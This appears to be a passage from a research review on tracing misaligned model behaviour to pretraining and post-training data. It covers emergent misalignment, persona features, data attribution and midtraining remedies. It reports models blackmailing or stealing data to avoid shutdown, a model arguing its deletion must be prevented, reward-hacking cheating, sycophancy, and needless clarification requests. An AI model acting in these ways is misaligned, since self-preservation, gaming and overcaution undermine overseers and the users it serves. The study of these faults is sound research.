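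| The stories create a particular mechanism inside the model | A separately tested account that links the data, the model's internal states and its behaviour | That removing the stories is the best policy |

The claims need not come in this order. A developer can show that removing some text helps without knowing why, and a successful removal doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Matlin and colleagues apply the scheme to the toxicity study. In their account, the failed deletions showed that whole documents were the wrong unit, the token scores suggested a property to target, and the penalty experiment gave evidence that targeting it helps. The study didn't test whether the property carries over to a new corpus, or whether it finds harmful text better than a lightweight classifier given the same total compute.

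A failed removal is also ambiguous, because either the explanation or the scores could be wrong. Matlin and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with actual retraining on small models before giving up on an explanation. For a larger model, they suggest a limited trial near the end of training, which takes much less compute than a full run but measures only the effect of text the model sees late.

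## Attempts to trace misaligned behaviour to particular training data

Researchers have traced several kinds of misaligned behaviour to particular post-training examples, then changed those examples, retrained the model and found that the behaviour changed too. Two recent attempts to trace such behaviour to pretraining text did not include changing the text and retraining the model. Their explanations of where the behaviour came from are plausible, but the evidence also fits other explanations.

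### From misaligned models to web pages

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model on insecure code, it produced arguments for enslaving humans and malicious advice on topics unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice.

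A leading explanation is that pretraining leaves a model with internal representations, called persona features, of many kinds of character, including cruel and deceitful ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the cruel ones. If this is right, the fine-tuning data only triggers the misbehaviour, and the character comes from pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the kind of pretraining text it comes from.

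The researchers fine-tuned each of four open assistants of 7 to 27 billion parameters (one Llama, one Qwen and two of Google's Gemma models) on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They also made a matching version trained on good advice about the same subject. They sampled 30 replies to each of eight open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned replies 17 to 35 per cent of the time, and those trained on good advice almost never did.

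To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are tools that break a model's activations into many thousands of separate features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of content. For each feature they calculated

shift = average activation in the bad-advice model − average activation in the good-advice model

over 44 prompts. Both models had learned about the same subject, so a feature that rose only because of the medical vocabulary, for instance, should largely cancel out. Most of the features that shifted furthest concerned matters such as the structure of prompts. But in all four models, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) had become more active. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity had become less active.

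Vetter and colleagues picked 126 candidate features by hand and tested them by steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations. Of these, 25 made an ordinary assistant misaligned while at least 90 per cent of its replies stayed coherent. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned replies 62 per cent of the time, far more often than any of the fine-tuning did. Features drawn at random from the same lists had almost no effect. Steering could also reverse misalignment. In one Llama model, strengthening a feature for the assistant's description of its role cut misaligned replies from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent.

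This is good evidence that the features can control the behaviour. It's weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through any particular one of them, because the size of a feature's shift did not predict the effect of steering with it, and some features that strongly induced misalignment did little to remove it.

The researchers then looked for the features' origins. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the researchers substituted a million web pages from the corpus behind Olmo 3, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation. Pages near the top included fan-site descriptions of villains, dark role-play, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. The sarcasm features responded to mocking blog posts on many subjects. As a check,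 the researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 pages, and the feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases.

### Fine-tuning on the retrieved pages

The final experiment tested whether such pages could themselves cause emergent misalignment. For three features, the researchers selected 1,000 suitable pages and, for each page, had a language model write a user question that the page could answer. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter from the page but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other version, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The researchers also ran both procedures on randomly chosen pages.

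The table gives results for the two Gemma models, trained on 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate tested. Each cell shows the percentage of misaligned replies, then the percentage of incoherent ones.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, retrieved pages | 2.3 / 73.3 | 4.6 / 32.1 |
| Human-written, random pages | 3.8 / 66.3 | 1.7 / 37.1 |
| Model-written, from retrieved pages | 6.3 / 16.3 | 10.4 / 9.6 |
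| Model-written, from random pages | 3.8 / 9.2 | 4.0 / 8.8 |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent, whether or not the pages had anything to do with villains. The model-written pairs produced more misalignment, and pairs based on the retrieved pages produced more than pairs based on random ones. Pairs derived from one Gemma model's feature also produced misalignment when the researchers trained the other model on them. However, even the highest rate of misalignment was far below the 35 per cent that bad medical advice had produced in Gemma 3, and each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run and eight questions. Vetter and colleagues estimate that using retrieved pages multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 2.3, but warn that their significance test treats replies from one model as independent.

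The experiment can't establish that human-written text lacks something that model-written text has, because replies had to be coherent to count as misaligned, and a model that has started to write like a blog seldom gives a coherent answer. At a tenth of the learning rate, Gemma 3 was somewhat more coherent after training on the human-written pages, and it gave misaligned replies 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent after the model-written pairs. For this model, model-written text produced more misaligned replies than human-written text only with stronger training, where the human-written text did more damage to the model's ability to answer at all.

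Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini changed what the text recommends. A survivor's account of an abusive marriage will activate a feature for manipulation even though it doesn't endorse manipulation, but a question and answer inspired by it might explain how to manipulate a partner. Vetter and colleagues suggest testing human-written answers in the same question-and-answer format, which would separate the effect of the format from that of the phrasing.

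They also suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role rather than teaching the model a new one. The model-written pairs would then work because they show the assistant speaking as the villain. This fits the steering results, since the features that steering strengthened were already in the model. It would also mean that the fine-tuning experiment provides little evidence about which pages created the character.

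The main difficulty with using fine-tuning to test a claim about pretraining is that the two train a model under different conditions. During pretraining, a model learns what villains are like from a vast number of passages while it is still forming its basic representations. Fine-tuning instead shows a finished assistant perhaps 1,000 more such pages, through a small adapter. The original pages may have been essential to the misaligned behaviour even if fine-tuning doesn't produce it, and they may have been unnecessary even if it does, because the new training could have taught the behaviour by itself.

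The ranking has a similar weakness. A feature for villains will activate on a villain in a novel published after the model was trained, so its activation shows what the feature represents, not where the model learned it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is correlational, and say they did not have the budget to add or remove such pages during pretraining or midtraining. The closest experiment is by Tice and colleagues. Their four corpora made no consistent difference to emergent misalignment, but the corpora varied in their text about AI, not in their text about villains generally.

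### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

Anthropic has made a more specific claim about a better-known behaviour, blackmail. In 2025 it tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent with access to company email learned that it would be shut down and could prevent this by blackmailing the person responsible. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of trials. Silicon Canals notes that this rate applies to that artificial situation and not to ordinary use.

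When Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* in May 2026, it wrote on X that it believed "the original source of the behaviour" was internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Ars Technica covered the statement in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Silicon Canals at first presented internet science fiction as a proven cause, but published a correction on 3 October.

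Anthropic is more cautious in its technical post. The researchers considered whether post-training could have created the behaviour, either because training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally rewarded it, or because other training, such as training for capabilities, generalised badly. They now think that a gap in safety training was "largely responsible", and that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining in situations that safety training didn't cover. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, so it may not have covered an agent working through a company's email. The researchers add that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. This is a separate claim, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gap in safety training.

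In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used another name. This suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character, and that the model relied more on behaviour learned before that training when it played another character. But it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, and the comparison doesn't identify which text it learned the earlier behaviour from.

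Anthropic also tried to change the model's expectations directly. Its researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, none of them written to address blackmail, and then gave it generic chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

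To test whether post-training had caused the misaligned behaviour, Anthropic ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model. Alignment improved during the run, even in the version without the new documents. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its post-training had not caused the problem. However, these runs used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so they provide little evidence about whether rewards for programming or other agentic work had encouraged the behaviour in Claude 4.

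The experiments Anthropic describes all started from models that had already learned from the suspect text, and none compared them with a model pretrained without it. The result Tice and colleagues got by filtering text about AI makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but their models were much smaller and were tested on multiple-choice questions.

Claude could also have learned the blackmail plot from stories about people in its pretraining data, even if it had never read about an evil AI. Anthropic thinks Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. The scenario contains a secret affair, a threatened employee and a deadline, and in crime fiction a human character in that position might well turn to blackmail. The results of the name experiment and the new stories are compatible with either source, stories about people or stories about evil AI.

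### Why a remedy doesn't identify the cause

The experiment measured the effect of adding good stories, so its success does not confirm that the old stories were to blame. That claim is about the effect of removing bad stories. Suppose that removing every story about an evil AI would have reduced the blackmail rate only from 65 to 60 per cent, because the model had also learned about blackmail from crime novels. Adding 14 million tokens about admirable AIs could still have reduced the rate a great deal.

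Anthropic also trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests, but average misbehaviour over three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Anthropic then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests. Adding tool definitions to safety tasks that didn't need tools also helped.

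Each of these remedies probably strengthened good conduct in general, which would help wherever the bad conduct came from. Their success therefore doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because its training had included too few stories about kind AIs, too little ethical advice or too few irrelevant tools. As in OpenAI's experiment, the comparison model for the 14 million tokens of stories had no extra training, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way the stories portrayed AI. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand why its methods work and is unsure which features of the stories matter.

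A developer who wants to stop blackmail can still adopt the remedy without knowing the cause. The cause matters when deciding whether to remove certain fiction from the next pretraining corpus, and Anthropic's experiments provide little basis for that decision.

### Tracing a fault in Olmo's preference data

The evidence is much stronger when researchers can change the suspect data and train again. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did this for a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an older model in the Olmo family. The model usually refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It did so in 7.6 per cent of replies after DPO and almost never before, so the researchers knew that DPO was responsible before they started ranking data.

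The researchers had not been looking for this fault. They compared how DPO had changed the model's replies to real user prompts with the changes that individual preference pairs encouraged, and grouped similar changes together. One group contained harmful prompts that the model had begun to answer, along with preference pairs that favoured a compliant reply over a refusal. The Allen Institute had created these pairs unintentionally. It had sampled replies from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and GPT-4o sometimes gave harmful replies the higher grade.

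To rank all 378,341 pairs, Xiao and Aranguri represented both the fault and the data as directions in the activations of the model before DPO:

- For the fault, they subtracted the average activations for a harmless reply from those for a harmful one, and averaged the result over 150 prompts that triggered it.
- For each preference pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one.

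A pair scored highly if the two directions were similar. The researchers then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected replies, and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, which was 7.6 with the original data.

| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
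| At random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Similar gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Similar activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Toxicity, as rated by a language model | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen using activations cut harmful replies by more than 60 per cent, while removing random pairs made little difference. This is direct evidence that the chosen pairs, as a group, contributed to the fault. The 78 per cent reduction from swapping is harder to attribute entirely to the ranking, because swapping random pairs also cut harmful replies by about a third.

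The activation method's advantage over other methods is less certain. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, asking a language model to rate the replies for toxicity worked best. The published error ranges cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and the three runs with randomly chosen pairs removed differed by 1.5 points. But ranking the whole dataset with the activation method cost only about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model.

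Xiao and Aranguri also traced the fault to the models that had written the preferred replies. A few of these models supplied a disproportionately large share of the suspect pairs. Removing everything from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful replies to 2.3 per cent, or 1.2 per cent with a variant of the ranking, and mathematics scores did not fall substantially. A developer building the next dataset could check those models' replies more carefully or leave them out.

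### Attributing a concept instead of a reply

When an influence function explains the probability of a particular reply, its scores can depend on incidental words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the reply's probability with a concept inside the model. If v is a direction in the activations that represents "evil", and a(x) stands for the activations on a text x, then the behaviour to be explained is

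f = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. An example scores highly if training on it would push the model's activations towards "evil".

The full calculation is slow, so the researchers also derived shortcuts. If they ignore the curvature of the loss and simplify how parameters affect activations, the score becomes roughly

v · [a(training reply) − a(the model's own reply)]

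which measures how much more evil the training reply is than what the model would have written anyway. Dropping the model's own reply leaves v · a(training reply). This last version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They fine-tuned two models on each dataset, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and retrained. Removing the highest-ranked examples consistently made the models less evil, as judged by another language model. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model considerably more evil than training on the whole dataset. The concept-based scores separated the examples better than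 ordinary influence functions.

The shortcuts did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They did badly when the data contained mathematics mistakes, and the fastest shortcut sometimes failed entirely. The persona-feature study used a similar method, ranking web pages by how strongly they activate a feature. This ranking may be a poor guide to a page's influence, because web pages differ from an assistant's conversations at least as much as mathematics problems do.

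Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on real conversations written by volunteers. Between 2 and 3 per cent of the conversations were toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the English part raised its score for following conversations from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score slightly, from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of conversations that the fastest method ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of only 0.8.

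### Unequal effects of bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026) has the most careful retraining checks of these studies. In it, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 7B checkpoint on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They scored the examples with EK-FAC and with a simpler comparison of gradients, then retrained without the most or least influential ones. They did 12 training runs for each filter, varying the starting parameters and data order, so the results are much less likely to reflect one unusual run.

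When trained on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned replies about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55. All the examples were bad advice, so the influence scores reflected differences that a label of "harmful" would miss. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies, made no significant difference.

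The rankings were informative across their whole range. When the researchers divided the examples into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time, groups with higher influence scores generally produced more misalignment. The top group produced about 20 percentage points more than a random group, and the bottom group about 20 points less.

However, removing the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place, probably because the examples were redundant. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data, about 295 examples, made the model as misaligned as training on the full set did, so the thousands of examples that remained could easily make up for those removed. A small drop in misalignment after removal therefore doesn't mean that the removed examples were harmless.

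The most influential examples also differed between models. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama still helped, but less than using Olmo's own scores. A developer who traces a large model's behaviour by studying a smaller or more open one will probably lose some accuracy.

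Paulo and colleagues identified which groups of examples had more effect but could not explain why. The most influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but filtering by these properties worked less well than filtering by influence. Some of the difference between groups may come from how well the models learned the task itself, since models trained on the least influential fifth of examples also gave bad advice less reliably on the subject they were trained on.

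### What the same proof would take for pretraining

All three post-training studies had the complete dataset, a model from before the training in question, and a training run short enough to repeat. The main experiment on OLMo 2 alone required 24 retrained models. Complete training runs for 24 models the size of Olmo 3's largest would cost an estimated $66 million. Ranking the data would cost far less, roughly $300,000 for all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's mix, if scoring a pretraining document cost the same as scoring one of the preference pairs.

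To test Anthropic's explanation to the same standard, a developer would need at least four versions of a corpus: one complete, one without stories about evil AIs, one without stories about people who use blackmail, and one without an equal amount of unrelated fiction. It would train several models on each version, using different random seeds, and give them all the same post-training. If the stories about AI are the main source, removing them should reduce blackmail clearly more than removing either of the other collections. The developer would also have to remove summaries, reviews and discussions of those stories. Otherwise, the models could learn the same behaviour from the remaining texts, which would hide the effect, as partly happened with the bad advice.

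The models would also have to be capable of the behaviour. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained were too weak for long tasks with tools, and studying why models resort to blackmail requires one that can at least follow an email thread. Even the cheapest model suitable for this test may be too expensive to train a dozen times. Cheaper training, or a simpler task that reliably predicts the same behaviour, would make the experiment feasible.

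Researchers can already afford a partial test for emergent misalignment. They could take two copies of an open base model, continue training one on the pages that activate villain features and the other on random pages, and then fine-tune both on the same bad advice. If the first copy became more misaligned than the second over several runs, this would show that such pages can make a model more prone to emergent misalignment. If both became equally misaligned, the result would be inconclusive, because both copies would already have learned about villains from the original corpus.

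## Slow feedback, cost, and the preference for late-stage interventions

Developers can test new fine-tuning data much faster and more cheaply than new pretraining data, so late interventions are attractive even where the pretraining data may have a larger effect. Whether developers are right to prefer them depends partly on how well cheaper experiments can predict the results of full pretraining runs.

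### Two days or eight weeks

The Olmo team's SFT trials took about two days each, and its full training run took 56 days. Testing one pretraining change therefore takes about as long as 28 successive rounds of SFT, and the team can use the results of each round to plan the next.

Mistakes in pretraining also cost more to undo. If an SFT dataset makes a model worse, the developer can discard the result and start again from the same base model. If a pretraining corpus makes a model worse, the developer can get an unaffected model only by repeating some or all of the pretraining. Most will try to correct the problem in post-training instead.

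By the time the finished assistant is ready to test, the team has usually changed other things too. It may have collected newer web pages, rewritten a filter, enlarged the network or adopted a new post-training recipe. The assistant's scores reflect all these changes together, and the next model's post-training recipe may alter the effect of the corpus again.

Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including the behaviour behind the blackmail results. Anthropic published its explanation in May 2026, after it had released the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models.

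### What a pretraining experiment costs

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustment. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, so each model took 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²², operations.

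If results vary between seeds as much as assumed earlier, a researcher would need about 7 runs on each of two corpora to detect a 6-point change in misaligned choices. At roughly 20,000 chip-hours each, those 14 runs would take 280,000 chip-hours and cost $560,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 1,024 chips could finish them in about 11 days.

That is too much for most academic groups, but it is only about a fifth of the estimated cost of Olmo 3's largest model. A large company could easily afford it, so cost alone doesn't explain why repeated experiments of this size are rare. To run them, a company would also have to believe the results apply to the much larger models it sells.

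Repeating the experiment on those larger models quickly becomes impractical. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, needs a hundred times the compute, so 14 runs would cost $56 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated in June 2025 that xAI's Grok-3 had used about 20,000 times as much compute as one of the models in the Tice study. At that scale, even one extra run for comparison would be hard to justify.

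### Reasons that developers give

OpenAI researchers chose to study midtraining, which comes after pretraining, because midtraining interventions are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions" and therefore more likely to be adopted. Derisking an intervention means checking whether it causes problems before committing to it. The researchers added that the effects of earlier interventions might last better through reinforcement learning.

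Anthropic's researchers give a similar reason for using SFT. They could have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, and sometimes did, but ran most of their experiments on response quality with SFT because it is "easier to iterate with". They describe trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the work.

Claude wrote the conversations about ethical dilemmas in several steps, and the researchers trained models on versions that each left out one step. When Claude didn't revise the user's prompt, the misalignment rate was 2 per cent, about the same as with the full procedure. When Claude didn't rewrite the final reply to fit its constitution, the rate was 19 per cent. To make the same comparison with pretraining documents, the researchers would have needed a separate base model for each version.

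Google DeepMind's interpretability team had more trouble with midtraining than with SFT. In an informal research update, the team describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, and on conversations that demonstrate those traits. The conversations improved results on all four alignment tests, and the documents improved most of them. But the team spent many staff-weeks on midtraining without a positive result, and the training often severely reduced the model's capabilities.

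Researchers who favour earlier interventions also value quick feedback. Tice and colleagues recommend adding alignment documents late partly because a team can then improve the documents without retraining the whole base model.

These statements explain particular research choices and are not company policies. The broader claim, that developers neglect pretraining because post-training is cheaper, is an inference by outsiders. Biderman and colleagues make it, comparing AI development to a film crew that cuts costs by leaving its mistakes for post-production. Companies disclose little about how they select pretraining text, so some may already be adjusting it to influence values.

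### Small models as proxies

To plan a large model, developers train a series of small ones, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and predict the loss the large model will reach with a given amount of compute. Biderman and colleagues want to extend this kind of prediction from loss to properties such as bias and safety.

A small model may not show an effect that appears in larger ones. Baines and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of documents about their invented shipping world. None of these amounts affected its behaviour, but the documents did affect models with 12 to 110 billion parameters. A developer who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that the method didn't work.

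Tests on small models could also understate the effect in larger ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tests documents about compassion on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, predicts substantially larger effects in the most advanced models, because narrow fine-tuning caused much more emergent misalignment in GPT-4o than in open models. But OpenAI's o4-mini-sized model showed smaller differences than the models in the Tice study, and nobody knows how much of that was due to size. Developers therefore have no reliable way to adjust a small model's result for a larger model.

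A partly trained copy of the large model may be a better guide to its final values than a smaller model. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work on memorisation, in which a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted what it would end up memorising better than smaller, fully trained models did. If values behave similarly, developers could spot problems partway through pretraining and adjust the remaining data, though they would still have paid for the first part of the run.

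Another option is to shorten post-training. Baines and colleagues used a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training pipeline and left out its later stages. Anthropic ran a reduced pipeline of mainly alignment data on a smaller Claude model. The rate of agentic misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early, which supported the company's view that its safety training had a gap. But researchers can't use a shortened pipeline to measure the effects of the training it leaves out.

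### Branching from a late checkpoint

Developers can keep the model at full size and rerun only the end of training. To test the latest insertion point, Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, then ran SFT on about 4 billion. If each token took as much compute as in the full run, these two steps would take about 180 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for the base model. Fourteen such trials would cost about $5,000, mostly for SFT, not counting preference training and evaluation.

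At this price, researchers can afford to repeat a run with many seeds, but text added late may not have the same effect as text spread through pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* gives reasons why a late-stage experiment could overestimate or underestimate the effect of spreading the text through pretraining. The model may remember the documents better because it learned them last, or the documents might have worked better if they had been mixed in from the start.

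The two methods may even produce opposite results, as they did for the misalignment documents in the Tice study. If that difference wasn't due to chance, a developer relying on a late trial would have rejected documents that helped when spread through pretraining.

Baines and colleagues also used a shortcut called grafting, which avoids repeating post-training:

grafted assistant = existing assistant + (base model after new training − base model before it)

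The researchers trained a base model on the new documents, calculated how every parameter had changed, and added those changes to an existing assistant. They did this because they needed a model that could reason reliably, and post-training one themselves would have been expensive. The drawback is that the assistant's post-training happened before the changes were added, and it might have removed or redirected the documents' effects if it had come after.

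A simpler shortcut is to train the existing assistant directly on the documents, but the results can be hard to interpret. The Google DeepMind team found that some of its models stopped making harmful tool calls because they had lost the ability to use the tools. On a test that counts harmful actions, such a model looks the same as one that refuses. The team thinks starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, though it didn't test this separately.

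### Model Spec Midtraining

Midtraining can also be the intervention itself, in which case it doesn't matter whether the same text would have worked earlier in training. Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program proposed a version called Model Spec Midtraining in May 2026. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the model first trains on synthetic memos, reports, blog posts and case studies that discuss the spec, and then learns from examples of the desired behaviour.

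In one experiment, the documents that models trained on before fine-tuning determined what they learned from it. Researchers trained one of two identical models on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. They then fine-tuned both on the same statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie de Meaux. Afterward, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

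The main safety experiment used scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it will be shut down and can resist through blackmail, espionage or data theft. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned behaviour. Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers.

| Model | Starting rate | Deliberative alignment | Model Spec Midtraining |
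|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |

The method also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to get comparable results. In a comparison of different specs, explaining the values behind the rules worked better than listing the rules alone. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes misinterpreted them in ways that justified harm. For instance, a model might argue that its own deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

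These large improvements show that text added after pretraining can strongly influence an agent's behaviour. But the researchers tested only one form of misalignment and did not test whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning. This second gap is important because in the shipping experiments, the effect of early documents shrank sharply after reinforcement learning when the model answered without reasoning.

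Google DeepMind's work on Gemini closely followed this method. Its early midtrained models could describe the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, so a developer who relied on a quick test of what the model knew about its intended values would have declared success too soon.

### Predicting behaviour before training

The shortest feedback loop would predict a dataset's effects without training on it at all. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to do this for fine-tuning data that looks harmless but gives a model an unexpected preference. Their method has three steps:

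1. Run each training example through the existing model and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. Average these activations over the examples, which gives one list of numbers, h, for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of h to its activations, and count how often it shows the preference.

If a is the model's normal activation in a layer, the altered activation is

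a + αh

where α sets the strength of the change. The parameters stay the same. The researchers hoped that adding the average would imitate the effect of training on the data.

They tested this on Qwen3-14B with four datasets, each designed to create a preference for one target: pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had removed any text that seemed related to the target. The table shows how often the model named the target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

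| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were fairly close. For Reagan, the method predicted a modest increase, but the model came to name him almost every time. For New York City, it predicted an increase, but the preference almost disappeared. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the data detected any of the four biases, so the method found signals that ordinary inspection missed. But it predicted the size of the effects unreliably, and in one case it got the direction wrong.

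The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the fine-tuned model, a developer couldn't make that choice before training. A larger α would not have fixed the Reagan prediction, because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense at high values.

The method took between 10 and 27 per cent of the computing time of fine-tuning, depending on the model and dataset, but fine-tuning on these datasets took only about half an hour to two hours on one chip. The saving would matter much more in pretraining, where the method is hardest to apply. Every example in a test dataset carried the same hidden bias, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder. In a pretraining corpus, the method would average over billions of documents on unrelated subjects. It also needs a trained model to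 process the examples, which doesn't exist at the start of pretraining.

Developers can also inspect the data itself. The Google DeepMind team wrote training examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example looked reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team then built a tool that uses a language model to find and count repeated patterns in a dataset. The team argues that finding such patterns before training is cheaper than discovering them in later tests.

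However, finding a pattern doesn't establish its effect. The tool showed that many examples opened by validating the user's feelings, which seemed a likely reason the model too readily confirmed users' delusions. The team removed those examples and retrained the model. It opened with validation less often, but it confirmed delusions roughly as much as before. The team could discover this because retraining was quick. A similar mistake about pretraining data might go unnoticed for several generations of models.

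### Does post-training matter more?

If pretraining has little influence on values, developers lose little by focusing on later stages. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is a "minority influence" on alignment. The group publishes scenarios about advanced AI and was responding to critics who feared that such stories would teach models to misbehave.

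The group mainly argues that present models behave as their developers train them to. Claude mostly acts like a helpful assistant rather than a film robot, and it seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most web text doesn't reflect. The group attributes unintended behaviour such as sycophancy mainly to faulty rewards in post-training. It also expects post-training to become more influential as developers spend a larger share of compute on it, though it admits that no formal argument connects a stage's share of compute to its influence on a model's values.

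The group also cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats by exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored. This version cheated more than one trained on documents saying that Claude never cheats this way. But the cheating dropped sharply after any post-training that addressed the model's behaviour, even though the documents came late in training, when they should have been especially influential.

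This is reasonable evidence that post-training can override early text in the situations post-training covers, but it is weaker evidence about other situations. A commenter on the post objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining text when post-training gives it no guidance, and Anthropic later gave a similar explanation for blackmail. The claim about sycophancy also looks weaker now, because Huang and Cai found that most models develop their average level of sycophancy before post-training.

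A stage's share of the total influence is also a poor guide to where a developer should spend additional money, because it doesn't measure how much a particular change would improve the finished model or what that change would cost. Fine-tuning would still be the better choice if a week of it reliably removed a bad tendency that came mostly from pretraining. But work on pretraining could be worth a great deal if pretraining's influence, though small, decided how the model acts in rare, dangerous situations.

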